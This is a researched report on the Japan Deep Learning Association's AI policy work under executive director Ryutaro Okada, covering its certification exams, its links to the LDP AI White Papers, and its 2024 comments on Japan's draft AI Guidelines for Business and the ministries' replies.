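# The Japan Deep Learning Association's AI policy proposals and public comments to the Japanese government under Ryutaro Okada

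## JDLA, Ryutaro Okada and the routes into Japanese AI policy

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) is an industry association of companies and researchers who work with deep learning, the technique behind most present-day AI, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, has chaired it since its founding in June 2017. JDLA is best known for its AI certification exams, but it also tries to shape government policy. It gave input to the ruling party's AI White Papers and commented in early 2024 on the draft AI Guidelines for Business, the government's non-binding guidance for companies. Its executive director, Ryutaro Okada, then sat on the AI Policy Study Group, which began examining in August 2024 whether Japan needed an AI law.

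### The association and its exams

JDLA grew out of a group of start-ups built around deep learning, which argued for about a year over what such a body should do. *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* (2018), a set of JDLA slides on AI, society and training, gives two reasons for founding it. The first was commercial, as Japan had lost on the internet and the start-ups did not want to lose on deep learning. The second was that "AI" had become what they called a suitcase word, because anything fits inside it. If buyers cannot tell good work from bad, the bad drives out the good, so JDLA wanted to certify people who had the skills. In his chairman's message on JDLA's English website, Matsuo calls running exams the association's first and most important activity. He later lists law, privacy and ethics as subjects on which JDLA can bring companies and government representatives together.

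JDLA runs two main exams. The G test is for people who use AI in business, and candidates answer about 200 multiple-choice questions at home in two hours. The E qualification is for engineers, who must first complete a JDLA-accredited course. By July 2024, 80,087 of the 121,123 G test candidates had passed, as had 7,885 of the 10,915 candidates for the E qualification.

At the end of 2018, JDLA had 19 full member companies, 12 individual experts and 15 supporting companies. Okada reported 45 full members, 20 experts, 50 supporting companies and 25 government members at a government meeting on 2 August 2024, in the AI Strategy Council's *構成員提出資料* (2024), a file of papers submitted by the meeting's members. A list from the previous month shows that the 25 government members were prefectures, cities and boards of education, with no national ministries.

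The board has both professors and people from companies that sell AI or the hardware for it, including a senior director at NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI Japan. Rules on AI affect those companies directly. JDLA's stated purpose is to make Japanese industry more competitive through deep learning. Its policy work falls under "Advising Society", one of its five official activities. JDLA describes this as giving information to the administration and the legislature so that the technology develops in an ethical and healthy way. Its comments to government are best read as those of an industry body with many academics in it.

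### Okada's post

Okada is JDLA's *senmu riji*, which JDLA translates as "executive director". The title refers to a board member who runs an organisation from day to day. According to his slides for a talk in Ehime on training people for the AI era (Okada 2024, *AI時代に求められる人材育成*), he co-founded the AI company ABEJA in 2012, became JDLA's secretary-general at its founding in 2017 and joined its board in 2018. He doesn't say when he became executive director, but he held the title by July 2024.

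Okada very probably still holds the post in late 2026, as JDLA's English website listed him on the board as executive director in August 2026. The English page may be out of date, though, because the site's office address differs from the one in Nikkei Business Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート* (2026), a sponsored interview with Matsuo.

### Three routes to the people who write policy

An association such as JDLA has no formal power over Japanese policy, but it has three regular ways to reach the people who do. Each leaves a different kind of record.

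One route into AI policy is through the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led almost every government since 1955. Its policy committees review bills before the cabinet sends them to parliament. When the party sets up a team on a new subject, the team invites companies, researchers and associations to hearings, then writes proposals that ministers may take up. Witnesses can have real influence at this early stage, but the party does not have to publish what they said, so outsiders often have only the finished proposals to go on.

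Ministries and the Cabinet Office also appoint outside members to expert councils. The most important one on AI is the AI Strategy Council, which the government set up in May 2023 with Matsuo as chair. Within the month it produced *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional summary of the issues. The council's members wrote it after intensive discussions with a team of officials under Hideki Murai, an aide to the prime minister. Because members write such documents jointly, readers can seldom trace a sentence to one of them. The papers that members submit under their own names are more useful for identifying individual contributions.

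Public comment is open to everyone. A ministry publishes a draft, takes written opinions, and then publishes a summary of them with its replies. In its 2023 paper, the AI Strategy Council urged the government to listen widely to the public and to businesses when turning the council's points into policy. Commenters have less standing than council members and usually contribute later, after officials have settled the structure of the text. But of the three routes, public comment is the best for finding out what an association wanted and what it got, because the request and the answer are both in writing.

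### Soft law, hard law and the risk-based approach

Much of the Japanese debate was about how binding the rules for AI should be. Hard law is binding legislation and regulation. Soft law is guidance with no legal penalty, which organisations follow voluntarily because the government or their customers expect them to. Officials can revise a guideline faster than parliament can amend a statute, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. The weakness is that a company can choose to ignore the guideline.

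A risk-based approach matches the effort spent on safeguards to the size and likelihood of the harm. A program that summarises meetings needs little checking, while one that screens job applicants needs much more. Legislators can write this approach into a binding law, as the European Union was doing in 2023 with a bill that banned or restricted uses of AI according to their level of risk. Voluntary guidelines can also use it, so supporting a risk-based approach does not imply a preference for hard or soft law.

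In its 2023 paper, the AI Strategy Council warned against treating hard and soft law as an either/or choice. It proposed that developers, service providers and users first assess their own risks and follow existing laws and guidelines, and that the government then look at whatever those rules could not handle. The council wanted "guardrails" partly because they would encourage companies to develop and use AI, and it asked the government to avoid excessive regulation.

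Fumiko Kudo, who took part in the same August 2024 meeting as Okada, argued in her paper for the AI Strategy Council that the risk-based approach was only a method. She wanted the members to first work out what the rules were for, starting from principles such as the rule of law, fundamental rights and due process. This seems right, because ranking harms by size requires some view of what counts as a harm. Kudo also warned against defining AI too closely in statutes, because changes in the technology could leave them without effect. She suggested leaving details to ministerial orders and technical standards, while keeping enough in the statute to guide them. Neither Okada nor JDLA formally endorsed these views.

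### JDLA's policy work before generative AI

JDLA's early dealings with government were mostly about training. On 19 December 2018 it gave a presentation at the Cabinet Office event "Pitch to the Minister", a more direct approach than any of the three regular routes. The title slide carries only the association's name, so the presentation counts as JDLA's position and not as Okada's personal one. By then JDLA had held the G test three times, with 6,292 applications, and the E qualification once, with 342.

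JDLA's *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* ended with a goal of 100,000 people and a request that the minister build on the exams with support for companies, schools and local governments. It did not ask for any change in the law on AI. JDLA charges for the exams, so the request also served its own interests. JDLA did not say whether the 100,000 meant people who took the exams or people who passed them. The number of G test candidates exceeded 100,000 in 2023, but the number who had passed was still below that in July 2024.

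The same slides mention some work closer to regulation. JDLA had a public affairs committee by then, and its committee on industrial use had made suggestions to the economy ministry while the ministry was drafting guidelines on contracts for AI and data. The slides do not describe these suggestions. The guidelines were a form of soft law that explained how a fair contract might look, and the committee was also trying to turn the finished version into a contract template short and clear enough for young start-up founders.

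From 2020 JDLA worked on such questions mostly in study groups. Under its guide for members, *研究会のご案内* (2020), the board picks each group's theme and names the chair, normally one of its own directors. A group meets eight to ten times a year to hear a speaker and discuss the talk. The secretariat publishes a group's reports once the board has approved them, so a published report has the association's backing, unlike a remark in the account of a meeting. According to a later edition of the guide (JDLA, 2022), the chair can also invite ministry officials as observers, which gave JDLA one more informal line to government.

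Two of the groups dealt with practical legal obstacles. One, under the director Mitsunori Nanno, worked on what "quality assurance" can mean in a contract for an AI system, since the parties often understood the term differently. It produced a handbook. The other looked at personal data in AI development, starting with images of faces.

The group on AI governance matters most for what came later. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on AI and society and a JDLA director, chaired the group, which began in the summer of 2020. It defined AI governance as the way many different actors manage and evaluate AI, a broader meaning than the company's internal controls that the term often refers to. The group called this whole arrangement the "AI governance ecosystem". In the group's view, whether people can trust a system depends on its developer, the company that deploys it, the auditors and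 other third parties who examine it, and the people it affects. The group posed the question of who manages and evaluates AI in the subtitle of its second report.

To test the idea, the group used a questionnaire and interviews with companies to find out which roles mattered in one field, human resources. It discussed the results on 3 June 2022, and JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第8回開催報告* (2022) records the comments without naming the speakers. One participant pointed out that calling for consultation with citizens is much easier than saying which citizens a company should talk to, and about what. Another raised the cost of controls. On audits, a participant observed that auditors had no guidelines for AI systems and might struggle to judge ethical questions, but could still do useful work by checking how the developers had identified and assessed the risks. The work was still at an early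 stage, and although the group had mapped the roles, nobody yet knew how to carry out several of them.

JDLA took on one of these outside roles itself in 2026, when it launched the "C certification". It examines whether a company knows what AI it uses, has a body responsible for the risks, and assesses and responds to those risks. Companies apply after a review by consultancies that are JDLA members, so JDLA and some of its members have a commercial interest in how much governance Japanese companies think they need.

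### Overlapping people, and three Okadas

Matsuo's two chairmanships are the clearest link between JDLA and the government. He was already well known in the ministries when JDLA began. A profile in his *ディープラーニングの進展と人づくり* lists him on panels of the economy, communications and labour ministries, the Cabinet Office and the financial regulator. Ema also sat on the AI Strategy Council, as did Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whom JDLA's *Association Member* lists as an expert member. Matsuo, Ema and Kitano were three of the eight people who signed the council's 2023 paper.

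They signed it as individual experts, and nothing in it is a JDLA statement. But the overlap still makes influence hard to judge. When a government paper matches JDLA's position, the association may have persuaded the officials, or Matsuo and Ema may have expressed the same opinion in both roles. Okada's 2024 talk in Ehime is a small example of how the material circulates. He showed a page from the LDP's first AI White Paper that quotes Matsuo, identified as a Tokyo professor, on the threat to white-collar work. He also used a slide, marked as copyright of Matsuo's laboratory, that praises Japan for having made the best possible moves on AI over the past year.

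Three people in these records share the surname Okada and are easy to confuse. Ryutaro Okada is JDLA's executive director. Atsushi Okada is a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto and was a member of the AI Strategy Council from its start; he does not represent JDLA. Yosuke Okada is chief executive of ABEJA, which Ryutaro co-founded, and has been a JDLA director since 2017. Yosuke chaired the study group on personal data, and according to the City of Kitakyushu's *講師略歴*, a sheet of speakers' profiles, he has sat on several government panels, including the one on contracts for AI and data. In the papers of the August 2024 meeting, the Cabinet Office labelled Ryutaro's slides "Okada (Ryu)", using the first character of his given name.

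## Input to the Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 3 February 2023 the LDP set up its project team on the evolution and implementation of AI, chaired by the legislator Masaaki Taira. The team held seven hearings by 23 March and published a White Paper in April. Five outside experts, four of them lawyers, helped sort the issues and write the text.

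JDLA's chairman, Yutaka Matsuo, spoke at one of these hearings, but as a university professor. The party did not list JDLA or Ryutaro Okada among the speakers or drafters for this White Paper or the 2024 and 2026 editions.

### Who spoke to the team in 2023

The fullest record is the team's draft, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March. It lists Matsuo as a speaker at the second meeting, on 17 February, alongside Kazuto Ataka of Keio University. Both the list and the footnote to Matsuo's quotation describe Matsuo as a professor at the University of Tokyo. Hiroaki Kitano, one of JDLA's expert members, spoke about data and computing power on 14 March, and the team listed him as head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. The Okada among the outside experts is the lawyer Atsushi Okada, not Ryutaro Okada.

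An association of companies that sell AI contract-review tools appeared under its own name at the team's session on regulation on 22 February. If JDLA had also given evidence as an association, the team would probably have listed it in the same way. JDLA may still have had informal contact with the team, which wrote that it had also consulted experts outside its meetings.

### Matsuo's slides of 17 February

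Matsuo almost certainly presented his slides, *AIの進化と日本の戦略* ("AI's Progress and Japan's Strategy", 2023), at the team's second meeting. The slides do not identify the occasion, but their date and subject match, and they contain, in nearly the same words, the sentence about white-collar work that the White Paper quotes. They carry the copyright of Matsuo's university laboratory and mention JDLA only in his biography, so they are not a JDLA submission.

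Much of the talk explained why large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, had improved so quickly. Matsuo stressed the importance of the scaling law, under which a model gets more accurate as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). He estimated that training GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, cost between several hundred million and several billion yen. But he thought technology explained only part of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had used human ratings to train it to avoid insults and harmful predictions, so a very large number of people could use it without causing a scandal. Those people found uses that surprised even researchers.

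He then offered three strategies for Japan:

- **Build large language models.** Tens of billions of yen would buy something comparable to ChatGPT, although its makers would have moved on by then. Matsuo considered this a cheap ticket into the contest, available only for a short time.
- **Build services on other companies' models.** Japanese firms could adapt foreign models for the home market through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This was the minimum Japan should do, but the firms would have to keep paying fees to the model's owner.
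- **Encourage people to use the tools.** Many Japanese organisations had been slow to digitise, and software that takes instructions in ordinary language might let them skip a stage, as African countries had gone straight to mobile phones without landlines.

Matsuo mentioned that some American schools and a scientific conference had restricted ChatGPT, but he proposed no laws or other rules for AI.

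### The recommendations, and what JDLA had asked for

The White Paper's recommendations hardly changed between the March draft and the final summary in April. One small change was replacing the recommendation for more Japanese-language data in AI training with one for more data about Japan.

The party's first request was a new national AI strategy and a central body to lead it. The government had updated its AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022 but had no plans to do so in 2023. JDLA also wanted a more competitive Japanese industry, but there is no record that it asked for a new strategy or a central body.

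The party wanted Japanese companies to learn to build AI from foreign platforms first, while the state kept investing in basic skills at home. Many of the experts it consulted agreed that Japan would struggle to build a competitive model quickly using only its own resources. This position is more cautious than Matsuo's first strategy and closer to his second. The White Paper quotes Matsuo at the start, the only member of JDLA's leadership it quotes there, but the party did not adopt his programme in full.

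The party also proposed shared national computing facilities, modelled on a cloud service run by a public research institute. It cited research showing that models improve sharply once training takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, which few organisations in Japan could afford. It wanted the government to prepare public records for AI training and to build a large collection of Japanese text. JDLA's earlier work on data had dealt with contracts and personal information, and there is no record of JDLA requesting public computing power in this period. Okada discussed both computing power and data in his Ehime talk, but that was in July 2024, and he relied largely on slides from the economy ministry and Matsuo.

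The party wanted pilot projects in the public sector to begin at once. Officials might use AI to draft answers to questions in parliament, take minutes, or check application forms for mistakes. JDLA had asked in 2018 for local governments to get help with training, whereas the party wanted ministries to change how they worked.

The party and JDLA were closest on training. The party called for more AI specialists, support for companies that retrain staff, and AI literacy in the school curriculum. JDLA had made a similar case to the minister in 2018. However, the White Paper did not mention JDLA's exams and based its proposals for specialists on the government's existing 2022 strategy, so the party could have reached the same position without JDLA's help.

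The party went further than JDLA had on regulation. Its team asked the government to examine measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democracy. JDLA had not publicly asked for a law in any of these areas. Japan had relied on soft law since 2019, and the team thought the disadvantages of a system completely unlike those of Europe and the United States would eventually outweigh the benefits. It still favoured guidelines for other matters, and it wanted quicker ways for companies to get relief from old rules.

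### JDLA's template for generative AI

JDLA's own response to ChatGPT was more practical. It held an online event on 9 March 2023, while the project team was still hearing witnesses, and on 1 May it published a free template on its website for organisations' internal rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other material). Okada said companies and local governments could use the template as it stood when writing their own rules. A list of AI guidelines on a personal website dates version 1.1 of the template to October 2023.

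Such rules matter because an employee who pastes a client's document into a chatbot may break a confidentiality agreement, and the chatbot's answer may be false or too similar to someone else's work. A company can make the rules binding on its staff even when no law requires them.

The Japan Users Association of Information Systems (JUAS), whose members are organisations that use IT, based its own guideline on JDLA's. JUAS (2025) sorted the dangers into five groups: infringement of intellectual property, misuse of personal information, false output, discriminatory output, and output that the user cannot protect as intellectual property. In one of its examples, an employee may ask a chatbot to summarise a competitor's advertisement and analyse the marketing strategy, but should not ask for a new advertisement that closely resembles it. JUAS reported that many companies used JDLA's template,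 and that Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University cited it.

A list of risks does not necessarily get people to use AI. JUAS's first team rewrote the material to make it less intimidating. In March 2026, a later JUAS team reorganised it around about 20 examples from different industries, each with its risks and recommended behaviour. That team cited a government survey in which 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States.

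In the White Paper, published weeks before the template, the party had also asked the government to ease managers' worries about AI and, if necessary, issue guidelines encouraging companies to experiment. JDLA supplied something similar without waiting for the government. It is unclear from the timing whether the White Paper prompted the template, because JDLA had been working on generative AI since at least early March.

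### The 2024 White Paper and the draft law

The project team continued its hearings after the first White Paper and, by its own count, consulted more than 80 experts over the next year, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. It published the results in April 2024 as *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*.

Matsuo appears twice in the list of 33 meetings, both times as a professor. He spoke in November 2023 on how Japan could win in AI, and in March 2024 he appeared with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a session on government policy for advanced systems. ABEJA, which Ryutaro Okada co-founded, presented its work on language models in September 2023, but the team recorded only the company's name. The team also heard from several associations, including the software industry group BSA, the AI Governance Association and Generative AI Japan, but not from JDLA.

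The 2024 paper called for making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. It proposed that companies normally assess and reduce their own risks under voluntary guidelines, with minimal binding law for models that posed extremely large risks. The party also asked for guidance on which AI skills people should learn, better teaching materials and ways to make skills visible. JDLA stood to gain from this last request because exams like its own are one way to show what skills people have, but the party did not mention such exams.

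Volunteers in the team's working group proposed hard law. On 16 February 2024, the law professor Naoto Ikegai and four lawyers, including Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, presented an outline for a "basic law for promoting responsible AI". Neither JDLA nor Ryutaro Okada appears among its drafters.

The outline covered developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The state would designate developers whose models passed some threshold of size and purpose, although the drafters left open how to measure either. A designated developer would have seven duties:

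1. have its own staff and outsiders test the AI for safety, especially in high-risk fields;
2. share information about risks with other companies and the government;
3. protect unpublished model weights (the trained parameters) from theft;
4. let third parties find and report weaknesses;
5. adopt a way to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
6. publish what its AI can and cannot do;
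7. support research into the risks to society.

Companies or industry bodies would turn these duties into detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute. The government would review the reports, consult interested parties, publish its assessment and, where necessary, demand corrections. It could inspect a developer after an incident or a breach, and impose fines or criminal penalties. The proposal combined soft and hard law, since industry would write the detailed standards but the duties would be binding.

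BSA's response is a useful comparison because it is a recorded example of input from an industry body. In a seven-page submission on the outline, BSA (2024) supported the aims but wanted the law to focus on risky uses of AI, such as decisions on jobs or credit, rather than on foundation models as such. It also wanted to split responsibility between the companies that develop a system and those that deploy it. BSA feared that wide reporting duties would flood regulators with paperwork and expose trade secrets, and it asked the party to drop mandatory outside testing because auditors had no mature standards to apply.

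A participant in JDLA's governance group noticed the same lack of standards in 2022, but no JDLA response to the outline is on record. BSA's objection to outside testing seems too strong. Immature standards are a good reason to limit what an audit certifies, but a company's own staff may miss problems that outsiders would find.

### White Paper 2.0

The party's AI and web3 subcommittee published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) on 19 May 2026. By then the party was mainly concerned with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. It wanted Japan to control the parts of AI most important to the country and to work out which responsibilities should stay with people. It also wanted Japan to move from arguing over "more or less regulation" to "designing trust", in the words of the provisional English edition (2026).

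Matsuo spoke to the subcommittee on 25 February 2026, again as a professor, at a session on Japan's overall AI strategy. Neither the speakers' list nor the working group's membership includes JDLA or Ryutaro Okada. Atsushi Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, who had helped write the 2024 outline, were still advising the party as members of the working group.

The party now called that outline the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 AI law. That claim is only partly convincing, because the party was still asking the government to consider two of the outline's main features. It wanted tougher measures, possibly including penalties, against companies that ignored official requests under the Act, and continued study of whether developers of important AI systems should report on their safety arrangements.

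The party also argued that rules and technical controls would not be enough unless people understood the AI they used. It recommended more AI teaching from primary school onwards and retraining for adults of all ages, close to what JDLA had sought since 2018. It assigned this work to the Digital Agency and three ministries.

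## JDLA's comments on the draft AI Guidelines for Business, 2024

JDLA's requests are much easier to trace in the AI Guidelines for Business than in the party's White Papers, because the government published its responses to comments on the draft. The communications and economy ministries wrote the guidelines to merge and update three older documents on developing AI (2017), using it (2019) and governing it (2022). They took comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, as the communications ministry announced in its *Solicitation for Opinions on (Draft) AI Guidelines for business* (2024).

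The draft had a main part on what companies should do and a longer appendix on how to do it. It divided companies into AI developers, who build models and systems; AI providers, who turn them into products and services; and AI business users, who use those products and services at work. Ten sets of common guidelines, on subjects such as safety, transparency and innovation, applied to all three groups.

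People close to JDLA had already helped prepare the draft. The economy ministry's list of study group members includes Arisa Ema, who had chaired JDLA's group on AI governance, and Hiroshi Kitamura of the Community of Deep Learning Evangelists, a network for people who have passed JDLA's exams. The ministry did not list either as a JDLA representative. The draft followed from the 2023 paper by Matsuo's AI Strategy Council, and the ministries planned to report the finished guidelines to the council before publishing them.

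### Which comments were JDLA's

The ministries received 441 comments from 47 companies and other organisations, and 3,506 from individuals. In their replies, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024), they merged similar comments into entries and listed the organisations under each. An entry may contain several points without showing who made which. Ten entries name JDLA, and only two name it alone.

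JDLA does not seem to have published its own submission. The consultation rules limited each comment to 400 Japanese characters, including the reasons, and allowed the ministries to publish edited summaries while keeping the originals at their offices for anyone to inspect. The Japan Association of New Economy (2024), a business federation, published its submission, in which it began by reserving its final opinion until it had considered whether the guidelines amounted to excessive regulation. The ministries' file omits that reservation, so it may also omit points that JDLA made.

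JDLA very probably wrote the passages on risk and documentation in two of the merged entries. Both open with a Japanese phrase meaning "throughout the common guidelines". The same phrase opens a passage in an entry that names JDLA alone, and JDLA is the only organisation named on all three entries.

| Subject | Others named | The ministries' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of company | Asia Internet Coalition Japan (AICJ), AI Governance Association, Google, US Chamber of Commerce, BIPROGY, LY Corporation, individuals | For later revisions |
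| Safeguards in proportion to risk | AICJ, Google, electronics association JEITA, individuals | For later revisions |
| Data security methods | Intertech Research, Mitsubishi Electric | Already covered |
| Transparency reports | AICJ, AI Governance Association | For later revisions |
| Over-reliance on AI | None | Noted, with a pointer to a general principle |
| Innovation | AI Governance Association | For later revisions |
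| Examples of logs | Chowa Giken | For later revisions |
| Documentation | Chowa Giken | New footnote |
| Fail-safe methods | None | For later revisions |
| Support for soft law | Ten organisations | Noted as support |

"For later revisions" stands for a stock sentence in which the ministries said they would refer to the comment when they next updated the guidelines. They gave this reply to hundreds of points, without committing to any change.

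### Safeguards in proportion to risk

JDLA's main complaint was that the draft guidelines were not risk-based, although the ministries had presented them that way in an overview. It read the common guidelines as applying in full to every company, however small the risk. It expected companies that take compliance seriously to become too cautious, which would slow the use of AI in Japan. It also argued that start-ups had too few staff to carry out the measures at all.

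JDLA also worried about competition, arguing that Japanese companies tend to treat official guidelines as binding in practice, while foreign companies tend to see no duty to follow them. This is a good objection to careless soft law, because a voluntary rule burdens only the companies that obey it, whereas a statute would at least apply to their competitors too. However, the published summary gives no evidence for either tendency, and JDLA did not conclude that Japan needed a statute.

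JDLA identified the problem better than it addressed it. It wanted the guidelines to ask companies to identify the risks and then act as far as they considered necessary. This is more lenient than a risk-based approach, because a company that considered nothing necessary would still be following the guidelines. A better amendment would have tied each measure to the level of risk and left companies less room to excuse themselves.

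JDLA applied the same argument to over-reliance on AI in one of the two entries that are certainly its own. The draft called for companies to take "necessary measures" against problems such as automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. JDLA replied that over-reliance depends heavily on how much the person reading the output knows about AI, so no company can eliminate it. It wanted companies to take realistic measures suited to the risk, such as a warning.

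The ministries answered that they could not be more specific because the right measures depend on the model and the service. They pointed to a principle near the start of the guidelines, under which companies act voluntarily and take account of a system's purpose, its social context and their own resources. That principle addresses part of JDLA's complaint, but a small company reading the individual items might still miss it.

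Google had asked to soften the same sentence so that companies would only pay attention to the risk of over-reliance. The ministries merged this request with one from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, about AI that manipulates people, and promised to revise the text. They did not say which of the two requests they had accepted.

JDLA's other solo entry was about fail-safe methods, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. The draft asked developers to consider performance that would hold up in unexpected conditions, and the appendix gave fail-safes as one way to achieve it. JDLA feared that fail-safes would become a required feature that small firms could not afford to build. It suggested adding two simpler options: displaying a warning and stopping the system.

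This request was modest and practical. Stopping is often the safest thing a small system can do, although a warning would be of little use if an industrial robot were out of control. The ministries left the request for later revisions.

### The documentation footnote

Documentation was the only subject on which the ministries changed the text in response to an entry naming JDLA. In the draft version that the Cabinet Office posted in December 2023, developers were to document how they built a system, how they collected and labelled the data that affected its decisions, and which algorithms they used. As far as possible, a third party was to be able to verify this documentation.

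JDLA and Chowa Giken, an AI company, objected that this seemed to require the maximum amount of documentation regardless of the risk. They also found the meaning of "documentation" unclear. They argued that the work would take time and money and put Japanese developers behind foreign competitors in speed and investment.

JDLA proposed a replacement under which developers would first decide which records were worth keeping, given the risk. They would not have to produce documents as such, but it would be "desirable" for them to keep records that someone could check afterwards, taking some account of the work involved.

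The ministries announced a new footnote, number 22, under which developers do not need to keep records on paper or in any particular format, as long as they use suitable tools and the records are easy to check later. A developer could therefore rely on the change history and test results that its software already stores instead of writing a separate report, which probably saves a good deal of work.

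But the footnote only relaxed the form of the records. It did not let developers choose what to record according to risk, which was JDLA and Chowa Giken's first request. A company building a program to summarise meetings still had the same list of things to record as one building a program to screen job applicants, and could only appeal to the general principle about purpose and resources. The ministries also did not announce that they had softened the instruction to something merely desirable.

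### The case for keeping more records

Other commenters wanted companies to record more. One entry, which names the Recording Industry Association of Japan, Universal Music and the AI Governance Association, includes a demand that companies be required to log the individual works used in training and give this information to the people affected. The demand almost certainly came from the two music organisations. In another entry, the recording association asked for a guideline on how long to keep such information, so that companies would not delete it before rights holders could use it to seek a remedy.

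The Recording Industry Association of Japan (2024) had explained its underlying concern a week before the deadline, in a comment on a separate draft about copyright. Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to allow some uses of works without permission, including machine learning, on the assumption that they would do little harm to the market for those works. The association argued that nobody in 2018 had foreseen generative AI, which can learn from recordings and quickly produce huge amounts of competing material. It accepted that generative AI could also benefit creative work, but did not want rights holders to suffer losses that lawmakers had not anticipated.

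AICJ, an association of internet companies, also objected to storing logs for years, but because of the privacy risk, since logs can contain personal information. It proposed limiting storage to a "reasonable period".

The ministries adopted parts of both positions. They added that companies should keep documents "for a certain period", but did not specify how long. In the revised passage on logs, they also asked companies to choose the method, frequency and storage period based on how important the logs would be for investigating an accident, preventing another and proving liability. They did not require a list of training works.

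This is closer to JDLA's idea of choosing records by risk than anything in the documentation footnote, although JDLA's name is not on the entry. But it does not resolve the dispute with the record industry. JDLA was considering the cost to developers, while the recording association was considering losses to people outside the company. A program that generates songs may take income from musicians without endangering anyone's safety. Whether it needs detailed logs depends on which losses count as risks, the question Fumiko Kudo later raised in the AI Strategy Council.

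The Osaka branch of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of Japan's former outcast communities, wanted access to information for another reason. Some employers were introducing AI into recruitment, and the league wanted people to be able to demand an explanation of what data about these communities the systems used. Rejected applicants cannot easily judge a system from the outside, which is a strong argument for keeping thorough records of high-risk systems. This is compatible with JDLA's wish to spare low-risk ones.

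### Requests for clearer instructions

JDLA wanted a shorter document, but several of the entries naming it also ask for more detail. That detail could save small companies work too, if it spared them from guessing what the ministries expected.

One comment was about the appendix's instructions on logs, which said developers should record, for example, the data they had used during development, "etc." JDLA and Chowa Giken wanted more specific examples. The music organisations also wanted clearer instructions, but they wanted the logs to name every work.

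Another entry was about transparency reports, in which developers of advanced AI publish what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should and should not use them. It includes a prediction that companies will need a report for each project and a request for the ministries to provide a sample table of contents or framework. JDLA, AICJ and the AI Governance Association are all listed on the entry, so the request may not be JDLA's own.

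The entry on security contains three points and lists three organisations. The point about training data is probably JDLA's, because the other two resemble comments by Intertech Research and Mitsubishi Electric elsewhere in the file. The appendix recommended checking data against ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 25012, a standard for data quality, and the commenter asked what to look out for when doing so. The ministries replied that the main part already covered this, but the single sentence they cited only tells developers to take appropriate security measures throughout development, which does not answer the question.

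JDLA and seven other commenters or groups of commenters also questioned the ministries' three categories of company. International discussions, including the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, used "developers, deployers and users". A company that buys and uses an AI system would often be classed as a deployer abroad but as a business user in Japan. The commenters feared the difference would cause unnecessary confusion as countries aligned their rules, and asked the ministries to review the categories at a suitable time.

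### Innovation and soft law

The entry on innovation, probably mostly JDLA's, criticizes the balance of the whole draft. The ministries warned in the introduction that excessive safeguards could hold back AI, but the rest of the draft was overwhelmingly about risk. It had three short items on innovation, covering open innovation, compatibility between systems and information sharing. JDLA and the AI Governance Association wanted innovation covered in as much detail as risk. They suggested, among other things, that ministries and local governments use AI themselves to enlarge the market.

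The LDP project team had called for public-sector pilots a year earlier. The suggestion would have served the JDLA members that sell AI, but it was an odd one to make for company guidelines because such guidelines do not control what the government buys. AICJ, Google and LY Corporation took nearly the opposite position, arguing that education and innovation across society were mainly the government's job and that including them in guidelines for companies could interfere with the freedom to run a business.

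JDLA also supported the draft's use of soft law, along with ten other organisations, including Google, Microsoft Japan and a national association of consumer advisers. The reasons given in the entry are that AI changes quickly and that binding rules could discourage companies from developing or using it, so the government should remain cautious about hard law. JDLA may not have agreed with every sentence, since the entry also includes a point about warning users of copyright risks. But its support for non-binding guidelines is fairly clear and fits its other comments, which accept the guidelines and try to make them lighter or clearer.

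JDLA's name does not appear on the entries opposing external audits, which came from BSA and companies such as Workday and Microsoft Japan. It is also absent from those asking the ministries to have only the most powerful models tested by "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Version 1.0 and later revisions

The economy ministry's study group discussed the comments, the replies and a draft of version 1.0 on 14 March 2024. When the two ministries presented the results that month, they promised to keep updating the guidelines as circumstances changed. They issued version 1.0 in April, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by Yusuke Iino (2024), an economy ministry official.

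The ministries soon drafted a revision of the version 1.01 appendix, which changed its date from 2024 to 2025 and kept the same opening sections. The government issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, and the economy ministry (2026) published its appendix. Two years after JDLA's request, the appendix still used the categories of developer, provider and business user. It still had one additional item on innovation for developers and none for the other two groups.

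It did offer much more practical material. The section on how real organisations govern their AI grew from one page in the December 2023 draft to 22. The appendix also listed guides for particular fields, including healthcare, finance and schools. These additions partly provided the concrete help that JDLA and many others wanted, but there is no sign that JDLA's comments prompted them.

In the appendix to version 1.2, the ministry mentioned JDLA's G test and shorter Generative AI Test in its advice on AI literacy and training, and cited JDLA's 2023 template for rules on generative AI. None of the ten entries had asked for this. The appendix gives JDLA's exams a place in official guidance, which the LDP's first White Paper had not done.

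### Copyright and intellectual property

The government held two other consultations on AI in the same period. On 5 October 2023, the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat asked for opinions on intellectual property rights in the age of AI, according to the Japan Intellectual Property Association's response (2023). The Agency for Cultural Affairs took comments on its draft approach to AI and copyright from 23 January to 12 February 2024, according to SOFTIC (2024), a centre for software information. No JDLA comment on either is known.

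JDLA was indirectly linked to the first of these through its director Yosuke Okada, a member of the study group that considered the results. He missed the meeting where the group received them, according to the minutes of 11 December 2023.

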